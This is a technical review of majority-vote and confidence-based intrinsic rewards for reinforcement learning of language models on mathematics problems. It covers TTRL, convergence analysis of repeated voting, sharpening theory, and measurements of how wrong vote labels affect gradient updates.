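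To study the effect of difficulty, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of the five levels of MATH-500. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest level, but only from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. They conclude that the model lacked the prior knowledge to learn from the harder problems. The starting scores complicate this explanation, because the untrained model did worse on the easiest level than on the third, where it scored 36.3%. Its responses to the easiest problems also averaged about 2,300 tokens, which training shortened to about 620. Part of the gain may therefore have come from learning to finish a response properly rather than from getting better at mathematics.

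In another experiment, Zuo and colleagues compared rewards based on the vote with rewards based on the true answers to the test questions. The run with true answers, which would normally be cheating, shows how far training on those questions could go. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, TTRL's accuracy curve stayed close to that run's.

After training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average single-sample accuracy on AMC was more than 20 points above the original model's majority-vote accuracy over 16 samples (maj@16). A model that had only learned to repeat its original majority answers could not have exceeded that level. Maj@16 also rose during training, so later votes supplied better labels than the first ones. A model can't correct a wrong majority by voting again on the same question with unchanged parameters, so the improvement must come from the updates, including those from other questions.

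TTRL trains on the questions later used to measure its accuracy, though without their answers. Its scores therefore mean something different from those of a model seeing the questions for the first time, and Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons with conventionally trained models are not quite fair. They also tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on benchmarks other than the one used for training and found substantial improvements, so the model had not merely adapted to one set of questions. However, much of the evidence comes from Qwen models, which may have seen some benchmark problems before. Majority-vote rewards don't require training on test questions. Wilson and colleagues trained on 29,000 separate problems, only one of which exactly matched a MATH-500 problem.

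In a 2026 study, Wang and colleagues repeated TTRL with five instruction-tuned models, using 32 samples for the vote and eight for training. All five improved on MATH-500, by 4.7 to 17.1 points, while changes on GPQA-Diamond ranged from −0.8 to +2.6 points. Wang and colleagues reported the final version of each model, even if an earlier one had been better, because someone without the answers can't tell when accuracy begins to fall. Zuo and colleagues used statistics that need no labels, such as the randomness of the model's output, to help choose which version to keep. This difference may partly explain why Wang and colleagues found smaller gains, but their models also started from higher scores. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct began at 73.2%, about the score that the base version of that model reached after TTRL.

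### Other rewards based on agreement

Majority vote is one of many intrinsic rewards, which use only the policy's own outputs and probabilities. The table lists formulas collected by He and colleagues. In it, a(y) is the final answer of response y, G is the number of responses in the group, and L is the length of the response in tokens. At position t, π_t is the policy's probability distribution over tokens and y_t is the token generated. Sums and products run over all positions in the response.

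| Reward and example of its use | Formula for one response | What the program needs |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote (TTRL) | 1 if a(y) is the most frequent answer, otherwise 0 | several samples, an answer extractor and a rule for comparing answers |
| Vote across paraphrases (Co-Reward) | 1 if a(y) wins the vote on the original question, plus 1 if it wins the vote on a paraphrase | the same, plus a paraphrase and a second group of samples |
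| Meaning clusters (EMPO) | size of the cluster containing y, divided by G | several samples and a way to judge whether two responses mean the same |
| Self-certainty (INTUITOR) | (1/L) Σ KL(U ‖ π_t), where U gives every token equal probability | the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position |
| Token entropy (RENT) | −(1/L) Σ H(π_t), where H is entropy | the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position |
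| Average log probability (EM-RL) | (1/L) Σ log π_t(y_t) | the probabilities of the tokens written |
| Sequence probability (RLSC) | Π π_t(y_t) | the probabilities of the tokens written |
| Probability gap (RLSF) | average gap between the two most probable tokens, over the tokens of the final answer | the location of the answer and the two highest probabilities at each of its tokens |

Voting across paraphrases tests whether an answer depends on the wording of the question. With Co-Reward, a response can earn 0, 1 or 2, so an answer that wins the vote for only one wording earns less than one that wins both. A misconception about the underlying mathematics would probably affect the responses to both wordings, and the wrong answer would then earn the full reward.

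EMPO gives every answer a graded score instead of rewarding only the most common one. In the restaurant problem, if each answer forms its own cluster, the four samples with the wrong answer 96 get 0.4 each and the three correct ones get 0.3 each, which is also the group average. The correct samples therefore have a mean-centred advantage of 0, whereas majority vote would give them −0.4. EMPO still favours the wrong answer, but it doesn't suppress a close runner-up. In the group of 16 samples, however, every answer except the repeated one occurs once, so EMPO gives only two different rewards. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, EMPO's advantages are identical to those of majority vote.

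EMPO groups responses by meaning, so it can also handle answers without a fixed format. Its reward then depends on the procedure that decides whether two responses mean the same thing, so mistakes in that procedure become mistakes in the reward.

He and colleagues list two more complicated forms of agreement. RLCCF pools votes from several models and gives more weight to models whose own samples agree more. Part of the signal comes from outside the policy, so RLCCF is not strictly intrinsic, but different models may not share all their mistakes. CoVo scores the consistency and volatility of the intermediate reasoning in the responses.

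### Rewards based on confidence

The other formulas reward confidence, and the program can compute them for a single response. Self-certainty measures how far the policy's prediction for the next token is from a uniform distribution. Token entropy measures how spread out the prediction is, and the formula negates it so that a narrower prediction earns more. With a vocabulary of two tokens, an even split has a self-certainty of 0 and an entropy reward of −0.69. A 90–10 split has a self-certainty of 0.51 and an entropy reward of −0.33, so it earns a higher reward under both formulas.

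Average log probability and sequence probability depend only on the probabilities of the tokens the policy wrote. They differ mainly in how length affects them. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a response of 100 tokens has a sequence probability of 0.37 and one of 200 tokens has 0.13, while the average log probability is −0.01 for both. Sequence probability therefore favours short responses, even when a longer one contains better reasoning.

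Except for the probability gap, the confidence rewards don't require the program to find or compare final answers, so they can apply to essays as easily as to arithmetic. They also still differ between samples when the vote is unanimous, because samples with the same answer usually differ in confidence. Training can therefore keep changing how the policy words its responses after the answer has settled.

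However, a model can assign a high probability to every token of a mistaken calculation if the calculation has a familiar form. In the 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues, counting answers worked better than relying on the model's probabilities, as it had in the original self-consistency experiments. On MATH-500, RENT ended below TTRL for all five models, and two of its runs collapsed. Co-Reward did better than RENT but also stayed below TTRL. These runs used a fixed training budget, which may not have suited every method equally. When He and colleagues tuned each reward separately, self-certainty and majority vote deteriorated more slowly than entropy or sequence probability, so the choice of formula also matters among confidence rewards.

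## What repeated voting does to the answers to a single problem

In the restaurant problem, four of the ten samples give the wrong answer, 96, and three give the correct answer, 108, so the samples that answered 96 receive the reward. After the update, the program samples again and takes another vote. He et al. work out the result of repeating this process when the policy trains on only one problem.

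### One ideal step

They start from an objective with a KL penalty: the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference policy. The policy that maximises this objective has a known form,

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A vote gives a reward of 1 or 0. The formula therefore multiplies the probability of every response with the majority answer by e^(1/β), leaves the others as they were, and then scales everything down by the same factor. He and colleagues use the current policy as the reference at each step. If p is the majority answer's probability before the step and p′ its probability afterwards, then

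p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

An ideal step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), and the other answers keep their proportions to one another.

With β = 1, each step multiplies the odds by 2.72. The table shows three steps on the restaurant problem, with the shares among the ten samples taken as the policy's true probabilities.

| Ideal steps | Vote: 96 (wrong) | Vote: 108 (correct) | Verifier: 96 (wrong) | Verifier: 108 (correct) |
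|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 64% | 18% | 26% | 54% |
| 2 | 83% | 8% | 14% | 76% |
| 3 | 93% | 3% | 6% | 90% |

The arithmetic is the same in both cases except for which answer receives the factor. The damage from voting also becomes harder to repair. At the start, a group of 16 samples almost always contains the correct answer. After three steps of voting, only about 43% of such groups do, so a verifier introduced at that point would often have no correct answer to reward.

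This result depends on resetting the reference model at every step. If the reference stayed at the original model, the best policy for the same reward would answer 96 with probability 64%, however long training lasted. A KL penalty towards the original model can therefore prevent repeated voting from making the model certain of one answer.

The β in this derivation also can't be read off from the training runs. He and colleagues use no KL penalty in their default experiments. With the weight of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, a single ideal step would multiply the odds by e^25, or about 72 billion. Real training takes one small gradient step after each vote and moves only part of the way to the ideal policy.

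Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, each sample's advantage depends on the size of the majority. *JURY-RL* (2026) shows that when a share v of the group has the majority answer, the advantage is √((1 − v)/v) for samples that agree with it and −√(v/(1 − v)) for the rest. At v = 0.4 these are +1.22 and −0.82, and at v = 0.9 they are +0.33 and −3. When the majority is wrong, each remaining correct sample therefore receives a larger penalty as the majority grows.

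### Does the majority always reach certainty?

He and colleagues prove that if this process is repeated, the probability of the majority answer converges to 1, assuming that every vote returns the same majority answer and that its probability rises at every step. The distance from 1 eventually shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/β) per step. The final policy gives only the initial majority answer, right or wrong. It can still word its responses in different ways, because responses with that answer keep their original proportions.

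The second assumption is too weak for this conclusion. The majority's probability could go from 40% to 45%, 47.5%, 48.75% and so on, rising every time without ever passing 50%. The proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger condition, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction η of the distance to the ideal step's target. Convergence then follows, but more slowly than the theorem states. Near certainty, the distance from 1 shrinks by a factor of

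1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β))

per step, which equals e^(−1/β) only if every step is a full ideal step. With β = 1 and η = 0.1, cutting the remaining distance to a tenth takes about 35 steps instead of two or three.

The proof also contains a small error, in an inequality that applies the final rate from the beginning, although progress is slower while the majority is small. In the table, the combined share of the other answers is multiplied by 0.59, then 0.47, then 0.41, and only later by close to 0.37. The error is easy to fix by using the rate at the majority's initial share, which gives a valid bound, so the conclusion holds under the stronger condition.

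To test the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. At the start, the most common answer to each problem made up between 6.6% and 15.1% of the samples. After 50 steps, the same answer made up between 98.5% and 99.8%.

*PowerFlow* (2026) avoids assuming a stable majority by replacing the result of each vote with its average over all possible votes. If one answer is the most probable at the start, exact updates with this average reward converge to it. This theorem explicitly excludes training on sampled votes, where chance can change the winner. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) had made a similar claim about majority-vote rewards.

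### Close races

Chance affects the majority answer more in ordinary training, where He and colleagues normally use eight samples, than in the test with 1,024. In a group of eight drawn from the restaurant distribution, 108 gets more votes than 96 about 29% of the time and ties with it another 16%. With 1,024 samples, 108 would tie or beat 96 in fewer than one in 10,000 groups.

*Co-RL* (2026) analyses the simplest case, in which two answers compete. On average, whichever answer has more than half of the probability gains more. An even split is an unstable equilibrium, since any chance deviation tends to grow. But if one answer has 80% of the probability and each vote uses 64 samples, the chance that it gets half of the votes or fewer is below one in a million. *SIMIT* (2026) uses this probability to bound the risk that a clear leader ever loses its lead over many rounds, and the bound holds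 for any number of competing answers.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculate the probability that the runner-up wins. In one of their simulated questions, with ten options, two close leaders and eight samples per vote, the runner-up won 30% of the runs. The lead usually changed for the last time long before either answer approached certainty. In the simplest version of their model, the runner-up wins with probability

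P(Y > g / (s√η))

where Y is a standard normal variable, g is the initial gap between the log probabilities of the two leaders, s measures the noise in the votes, and η is now the size of a training step. Smaller steps average over more votes before the race is decided, which favours the initial leader. By this formula, steps a quarter as large would reduce the runner-up's chance from 30% to about 15%.

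In a real network, the answers to one question also share parameters. When training pushes down the unpopular answers, it can also lower one of the leading answers, and the runner-up may then win even without a lucky vote. Hwang and colleagues tested a version of the model that includes this effect on multiple-choice questions with three language models. Predictions made before training matched the winning answers better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards. In the question sets they went on training for 300 steps, the answer that had reached 95% kept its lead in all 1,792 decided questions. These experiments used single-token answers, so they don't show how often a long derivation loses a close race.

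Developers can try to slow the policy's convergence on one answer by adding an exploration term to the reward or loss, which keeps the policy spread over many answers. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) study this for a single problem. Their reward is the probability that another sample agrees, and their exploration term pulls the policy towards giving every answer equal probability. With ten possible answers, the policy almost always settles on the answer that was most probable at the start if the term's weight is below 0.1. Above about 0.28, it spreads evenly over all the answers. Between these weights, the outcome depends on the policy's initial probabilities.

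Exploration that treats all answers alike preserves their ranking by probability, so it can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing but can't make it the majority. When Hwang and Hwang added a bonus for rare answers to TTRL on MATH-500, the bonus prevented collapse and raised pass@32 but, as expected, lowered pass@1.

### What one problem alone leaves out

The most important assumption in all these single-problem results is that only training on the restaurant problem changes the probabilities of 96 and 108. In a real batch, the other problems change them too, and the theorem doesn't limit the size or direction of that effect.

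He and colleagues showed this difference in one experiment. They sampled eight responses to each of 1,024 problems once, then made 1,024 updates using only the rewards from those first votes. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, as the formula predicts for a fixed reward, but accuracy on three separate competition benchmarks fell to zero. The formula does not cover problems outside the training set. Training on one problem also sometimes corrects the answer to another.

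They also trained a separate copy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each of 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems for 100 epochs, to see what happens without other problems in the batch. The reward was average log probability, one of the confidence rewards. They evaluated each model with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every position.

Training changed whether the greedy answer was correct on only three of the 25 problems. Two became correct and one became wrong. On the other 22, training strengthened the model's existing preference, whether right or wrong.

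The three changes fit the same pattern. In the two corrected cases, the sample with the highest reward was usually correct while the greedy answer was still wrong, and training changed the greedy answer to match. In the third case, the sample with the highest reward kept switching between correct and wrong. With 25 problems, the true rate of such changes could plausibly be from 3% to 31%. The experiment also used a confidence reward, so it supports the general idea of amplification more than the theorem about votes.

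### Sharpening as a search for the most probable response

Amplifying a model's existing preferences can help even though it adds no information to the model. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains the gain as saved computation. A model can easily calculate the probability of a response it is shown, but finding the most probable of all possible responses is computationally intractable in the worst case.

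Greedy decoding can miss the most probable response. Suppose a model begins its response with token A 60% of the time and with token B 40% of the time. After A it has ten equally likely continuations, while after B it writes the same continuation 90% of the time. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a response with a probability of 6%, although the most probable response starts with B and has a probability of 36%.

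Huang and colleagues call any score computed from the original model a self-reward, and they define sharpening as training that moves the model towards responses with a high self-reward. Most of their theory uses the log probability of the whole response as the self-reward. A model is (ε, δ)-sharpened if, for at least a share 1 − ε of prompts, it gives the original model's most probable response a probability of at least 1 − δ. Greedy decoding is certain to find any response that has more than half of the probability.

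The cost of getting there depends on how often the original model produces the response that training is looking for. The theory measures this with a coverage coefficient,

C = average over prompts of 1 / π_base(y* | x)

where π_base is the original model and y* its most probable response. If the model produces that response 1% of the time on every prompt, C is 100. In the worst case, a method that only samples responses and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to C/ε². For long responses, C can be enormous, because even the most probable exact sequence of words may be very rare.

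Voting makes the target easier to reach because it pools all responses with the same answer. Under voting, a response's self-reward is approximately the total probability of its answer. The answer 96 can have 40% of the probability even if each individual response ending in 96 is rare.

Huang and colleagues analyse two ways to sharpen a model. The first draws many responses per prompt, keeps the most probable one and fine-tunes the model to imitate it. When the original model has good coverage, this is close to the best that any method of this kind can do. The second uses reinforcement learning with the original model's log probability as the reward and a KL penalty of weight β. Its ideal result is

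π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1, this squares every probability and rescales the results. If each restaurant answer were a single response, the probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would become 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%. One ideal step of voting reduces the correct answer to 18%, but this reward leaves it at 30% because answers with similar probabilities earn similar rewards. For the same reason, reinforcement learning needs many more samples to separate two responses that are almost equally probable. However, versions of reinforcement learning that deliberately explore can avoid the dependence on C for some classes of models.

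Whether the most probable response is correct has to be tested, because none of these results guarantees it. Huang and colleagues drew 50 responses per prompt and kept the most probable one. For every combination of model and task they tried, this was more accurate than a single random sample, and on every dataset it beat greedy decoding for at least one model. Majority voting usually gave larger gains than selecting by the probability of the whole response. Selecting by probability sometimes hurt, either because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be useful or because the method favoured short responses that left out the reasoning.

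They then fine-tuned models on the selected responses in four combinations of model and task. Accuracy rose by 1.8% to 19.2% compared with greedy decoding from the original model. These figures are probably optimistic, because the experiment covered only combinations that had looked promising, and each figure comes from the best version in its training run.

### How much can self-checking add?

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure what a model can gain when it recognises good responses better than it produces them. The model generates responses, scores them itself, and gives more weight to those with high scores. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the reweighted responses minus the accuracy of the original ones. If training then imitates the reweighted responses with a loss of accuracy of at most e, the model improves by at least

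gap − e

The gap is positive when correct responses tend to receive more weight than wrong ones. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is a special case in which the weights are exp(score/β).

Song and colleagues measured the gap by asking models to judge their own responses, and the results varied greatly by task. On mathematics problems, the smallest models had a gap of zero or below with nearly every judging method. With some methods, the gap as a share of the remaining errors grew steadily with pre-training computation.

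On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one percentage point even for a 72-billion-parameter model that answered 41% of them correctly. A model that never learned a fact has little to check its answer against. On small Sudoku puzzles, the same model solved only 9% but had a gap of 17 points. The smaller models in its family had almost no gap on Sudoku, which shows that a task with simple rules for checking a solution can still be too hard for a particular model to check.

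On grade-school mathematics, repeating the process shrank the gap almost to zero within two or three rounds, for models of very different sizes.

Majority voting fits the same framework, with the vote as the score. In the restaurant problem at β = 1, reweighting by the vote lowers accuracy from 30% to 18%, a gap of −12 points. On a problem with the same shares but where the correct answer is the most common one, accuracy rises from 40% to 64%, a gap of +24 points. Across a mix of the two kinds of problem, voting raises average accuracy as long as more than a third of the majorities are correct. Average accuracy can therefore improve while most majorities are wrong, even if reweighting the answers to one problem doesn't affect the others.

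Once every problem has settled on its initial majority answer, however, reweighting has no further effect, and accuracy stops at the original model's label accuracy. Zuo and colleagues' run on AMC ended more than 20 points above that level. Near-ties between answers are unlikely to explain such a large excess on their own, because chance can also replace a correct leading answer with a wrong one.

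Formatting may account for some of the gain. Song and colleagues found that two of their models improved by more than the gap predicted after one round, because they had learned to put their answers in the required format. If the original model often fails to give a readable answer, its voting score understates how well it reasons. The rest of the gain probably comes from problems where the majority answer was wrong at first and updates from other problems corrected it.

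## Why wrong majority answers can still improve the model

A theory that treats each problem separately, such as Wang and colleagues', can't explain how training on some problems corrects a wrong majority on another. Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error of a model trained on votes. The limit includes the share of wrong labels that neither larger votes nor more training problems can reduce. But it counts every wrong label as a full error, so it allows for much worse results than training usually produces. Wilson and colleagues collected six earlier comparisons in which the training problems were separate from the test. In these, majority voting produced 55% to 100% of the improvement that reference answers did.

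They argue that each step applies the sum of a whole batch's updates to shared parameters, so a wrong label does little harm unless its error points in the same direction as the errors from other wrong labels.

### How much a problem's own label matters

Wilson and colleagues tested how strongly eight problems affect one another in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They took a small step along one problem's gradient and measured how the model's output changed on that problem and on the others. A step along a problem's own gradient changed the model's output on that problem only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another problem's gradient did.

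Most of the change in a model's output on a prompt therefore comes from the other problems in the batch. With 64 prompts per batch, a prompt's own gradient accounted for between 0.18% and 0.83% of the change in its output, depending on the model. These percentages understate the contribution because the measure of change follows the square of the shift, falling about a hundredfold when the step shrinks tenfold. Measured by the shift itself, the contribution is roughly 4% to 9%, which is still small. With only eight prompts per batch, the reported share was much larger, up to 30% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

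In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 prompts had a wrong majority answer but at least one correct sampled answer. By a linear estimate, the vote-based update for the whole batch would still have made correct answers more likely on 82% of those prompts.

Wilson and colleagues also used the cosine to compare the batch update with the update a verifier would have made for each of these prompts alone. The cosine is 1 for updates in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The other prompts in the batch contributed 0.075 to the average cosine, almost the same as with reference answers (0.074). The prompt's own wrong label contributed 0.007. This was still positive, probably because a wrong vote gives a reward of 0 to the scattered wrong answers, as a verifier would.

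### When errors cancel and when they add up

Let G_ver be the batch update from the verifier and G_vote the update from majority voting on the same responses. The two differ only through prompts with a wrong majority. Wilson and colleagues split the difference into a part along G_ver and a part perpendicular to it:

G_vote = (1 − β) G_ver + E⊥

R = |E⊥| / |G_ver|

The shrinkage β is the fraction of the correct update that is missing from the voting update, and it has much the same effect as a smaller training step. The misdirection R measures how far the voting update moves the parameters in some other direction. The tangent of the angle between the two updates is R/(1 − β).

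In the restaurant problem, the wrong majority left out the appetizer. If the policy ignores the first item in every bill, the wrong labels on all such problems reward the same habit, and their errors accumulate. If instead one wrong majority leaves out an appetizer, another misreads a date and a third loses a minus sign, their errors have little in common and mostly cancel. Error coherence is the degree to which the errors on different prompts point the same way.

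The mathematics is that of adding arrows. If B gradients have typical length s and average alignment ρ, the length of their sum is

s √(B(1 + (B − 1)ρ))

For gradients of equal length, ρ is the average cosine between pairs. When ρ is 0, 256 gradients of length 1 add up to a length of 16, because they mostly cancel. When ρ is 0.02, the sum has a length of about 39.5.

Suppose 30% of the 256 prompts have wrong labels, and each error is as large as a typical correct gradient. If the errors, about 77 in total, have no alignment, they add up to a length of 8.8. The misdirection is then 8.8/39.5, or 0.22, which turns the update by about 12.5 degrees if there is no shrinkage. If the errors have an alignment of 0.04, they add up to 17.6, and the misdirection is 0.45, which turns the update by about 24 degrees under the same condition.

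The general formula is

R² = ε · (s_e/s_g)² · [1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

where ε is the share of prompts with a wrong majority, s_e and ρ_e are the typical size and alignment of the errors (counting only their perpendicular parts), and s_g and ρ_g are the size and alignment of the correct gradients. The table keeps the other numbers of the example fixed and changes the batch size.

| Prompts per batch | Misdirection, unaligned errors | Misdirection, errors aligned at 0.04 |
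|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 (26°) | 0.52 (27°) |
| 64 | 0.36 (20°) | 0.48 (26°) |
| 256 | 0.22 (12.5°) | 0.45 (24°) |
| 1,024 | 0.12 (7°) | 0.43 (23°) |
| 4,096 | 0.06 (3°) | 0.43 (23°) |
| Limit for very large batches | 0 | 0.42 (23°) |

The misdirection from unaligned errors shrinks toward zero as the batch grows, whatever the error rate, but the rate still matters in a batch of ordinary size. With 256 prompts, this misdirection rises from 0.22 to 0.31 when 60% of labels are wrong instead of 30%. Aligned errors leave a minimum misdirection of ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g), however large the batch.

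Errors can shrink the update as well as misdirect it. If every error pointed directly against the correct update, R would be zero, but the update would still shrink, and it would point backwards once β passed 1. A small R is therefore reassuring only if β is also well below 1.

### Measuring the direction of an update

Wilson and colleagues recorded the gradient of every response, compressed to 65,536 numbers. An update is a weighted sum of these gradients, so they could calculate the update any reward would have produced from the same responses.

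A direct comparison of two updates has no obvious passing mark, because even two verifier updates from different prompts disagree. Each contains a common part and a part that depends on which prompts happened to be in the batch. Wilson and colleagues therefore divided the prompts at random into two halves and calculated three cosines:

- X, between the vote update on one half and the verifier update on the other
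- Y, between the verifier updates on the two halves
- Z, between the vote updates on the two halves

Y measures how consistent the verifier is on new prompts, which makes it a fair standard for the vote. Random selection of prompts lowers all three cosines. Dividing X by √(YZ) removes that effect and estimates the cosine that very large batches would give. Charles Spearman introduced this correction in 1904 to compare imperfect measurements. The results below are averages over many random divisions, at the start of training.

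| Model | Verifier with verifier (Y) | Vote with verifier (X) | Estimated cosine for very large batches (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 (0.965 to 1.043) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 (0.988 to 1.006) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 (0.968 to 1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 (0.921 to 1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 (0.940 to 1.073) |

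A true cosine can't exceed 1, but an estimate can because of sampling error. All five estimates are close to 1, so with enough prompts the vote and the verifier would move the model in nearly the same direction. The evidence is strongest for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the interval includes a cosine of 0.92, or an angle of about 23 degrees.

The measured alignments fit the explanation. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the average cosine between the verifier's gradients for different prompts was 0.022 where the majority was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. The corresponding averages for the vote's errors were 0.0004 and 0.0002, about the same as for a random reward. At these values, the part of the correct update that prompts share outweighs the part specific to each prompt once a batch has more than a few dozen prompts.

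The vote and verifier updates agree less well in real batches than in very large ones. For the first batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the cosine between the two updates on the same responses was 0.927, an angle of 22 degrees. That figure leaves out the 92 of 256 prompts on which the verifier gave no signal. Voting can still produce an update on such a prompt if the samples give different wrong answers. With all 256 prompts included, the estimated cosine for very large batches was still 0.985, but the misdirection in the actual batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The vote update also became longer, so the angle grew less than the misdirection, to about 28 degrees. Training also used those 92 prompts, so 28 degrees describes the first step better than 22.

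### The same error rate with different effects

Wilson and colleagues corrupted the verifier's rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base in two ways to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their alignment. One version reversed the rewards of randomly chosen responses. The other reversed the same share of rewards, but withheld the reward from the longest correct responses and gave it to the shortest wrong ones.

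At an error rate of 20%, the estimated cosine with the verifier's update was 1.011 for random reversals but only 0.287, an angle of 73 degrees, for reversals by the length rule. At 31%, the length rule gave a cosine of −0.129, so the update pointed slightly against the verifier's. The result for random reversals agrees with the formula for Youden's index J, in which random errors shrink the expected update but don't change its direction.

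The same test can compare other rewards with majority voting.

| Reward | Responses with a wrong reward | Estimated cosine with the verifier's update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Learned reward model | not defined | 0.982 |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty | 23.3% | 0.975 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for response length | not defined | 0.969 |
| Agreement with one randomly chosen response | 18.9% | 0.961 |
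| Response length | not defined | −0.415 |

The other rewards, except response length, fall only slightly short, with angles of 11 to 16 degrees. Wilson and colleagues attribute the shortfall to preferences that apply to every prompt, such as favouring confident answers. Majority voting also favours frequent answers, but its reward differs from the verifier's only where the most frequent answer is wrong. The length-adjusted self-certainty reward did much worse on the two instruction-tuned Llama models, with cosines of 0.76 and 0.79. Confidence is therefore a less reliable substitute than voting, at least at the start of training.

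The random reversals affect individual responses, whereas a wrong vote gives the wrong label to a whole group, so they imitate wrong votes only loosely. They show that a high error rate alone need not push the update in the wrong direction, but the case for voting depends on the direct measurements of its errors.

Coherence alone doesn't determine the damage either. The reward model's errors had an average alignment of 0.054, higher than the 0.043 for the length rule at 20%, yet its cosine was 0.982. A reward on a different scale can differ from the verifier's reward on every prompt and still favour the same responses. Much of the difference then lies along the correct update and changes only the update's size. Shared errors do the most harm when they are large and point in a different direction from the correct update.

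### Following the errors through training

An update in the right direction at one step doesn't guarantee that later updates will also point in the right direction. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 26 steps with each reward and focused on step 20. By then, the vote update was closer to the verifier's than at the start, with a cosine of 0.972, and it delivered 98% of the correct component. At step 10, the cosine was only 0.810. The verifier's updates also agreed unusually poorly with each other at that step. A second run with a different random seed showed the same dip, which remains unexplained.

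On MATH-500, training with majority-vote rewards raised single-sample accuracy by 23.7 points, and training with verifier rewards raised it by 26.2. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples (maj@64) rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with the verifier. Voting produced about 90% of the verifier's single-sample gain but only about a quarter of its gain in maj@64. Most of the benefit of voting came from making one sample as reliable as a vote among the original model's samples.

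The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. After 20 steps of training with majority-vote rewards on other problems, the majority answer was correct on 13 of those 66 (19.7%). By comparison, 7.3% changed from wrong to right between two halves of the samples from a single model. Of the 68 majority answers that were originally correct, three became wrong. These numbers are small, but a theory that treats each problem separately predicts no corrections on problems outside the training set.

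Better formatting can't easily explain these corrections, because responses without a readable answer aren't counted in the vote. It may explain more of the single-sample gain. Only 67% of the original model's training responses had a readable answer, and this rose to 84% during the first eight steps of the run with reference answers. Both rewards give 0 to a response without a readable answer, so they train the model to give readable answers equally well, even when the majority is wrong.

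If batch noise explained why voting falls behind the verifier on maj@64, larger batches should narrow the gap. Wilson and colleagues doubled the batch to 512 prompts. After ten steps, maj@64 on the hardest problems was 0.545 with voting and 0.582 with the verifier. The interval for the difference, −0.7 to 8.6 points, is too wide to rule out some benefit from the larger batch.

Errors can also accumulate from one step to the next. Between steps 3 and 11, the average cosine between the vote's errors at different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for the verifier's updates. The length of the accumulated error grew as the number of steps to the power 0.594. Randomly reversing the errors' signs, which removes any consistent direction, gave a power of 0.540. The errors therefore accumulated slightly faster than a random walk.

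That small excess could matter in a longer run. By the formula for adding gradients, an alignment of 0.03 makes the shared part of the errors larger than the random part after about 33 steps, which is more steps than the whole run had. This alone wouldn't reverse training, because the correct updates are more strongly aligned, but either alignment may change during training. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports an extreme case of shared error, in which a policy trained on majority votes came to answer almost every problem with 1 and accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

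Labels from an old version of the policy also work less well, even when they are nearly as accurate. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues replaced the current policy's majority answers with those of the original model. Label accuracy fell only from 35% to 33%, but the labels delivered 63% of the correct update instead of 98%, and misdirection rose from 0.24 to 0.29.

The training runs used only one model, though the measurements at the start of training covered five. The cosines were computed from raw gradients, but the optimizer rescales these during training and may change their direction.

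### Training on problems that the model gets wrong

He et al. tested more directly whether training on wrong answers can correct a model's answers to other problems. They repeated their single-problem training, with the same confidence reward, on six MATH-500 problems where the response with the highest reward was usually wrong. Under greedy decoding, the model's answers to two problems it had not trained on still changed from wrong to correct.

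Cancellation within a batch can't explain this, because each batch contained only one problem. The choice of test problems suggests another explanation. The model had already learned to answer both correctly in the earlier runs, where the response with the highest reward was usually correct. A general increase in its preference for its most probable responses could therefore correct both answers, whichever problem caused the increase. The experiment shows that sharpening can spread between problems, but two favourable test cases don't show how often it helps.

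In a second experiment, He and colleagues used majority voting. They drew 64 responses to each problem in DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and selected 32 problems on which a wrong answer appeared in more than 40% of the responses. They then trained the model on these 32 problems, taking a majority vote over eight responses at each step. In a few early steps, one or two of the votes were correct. After about 100 steps, none were, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved.

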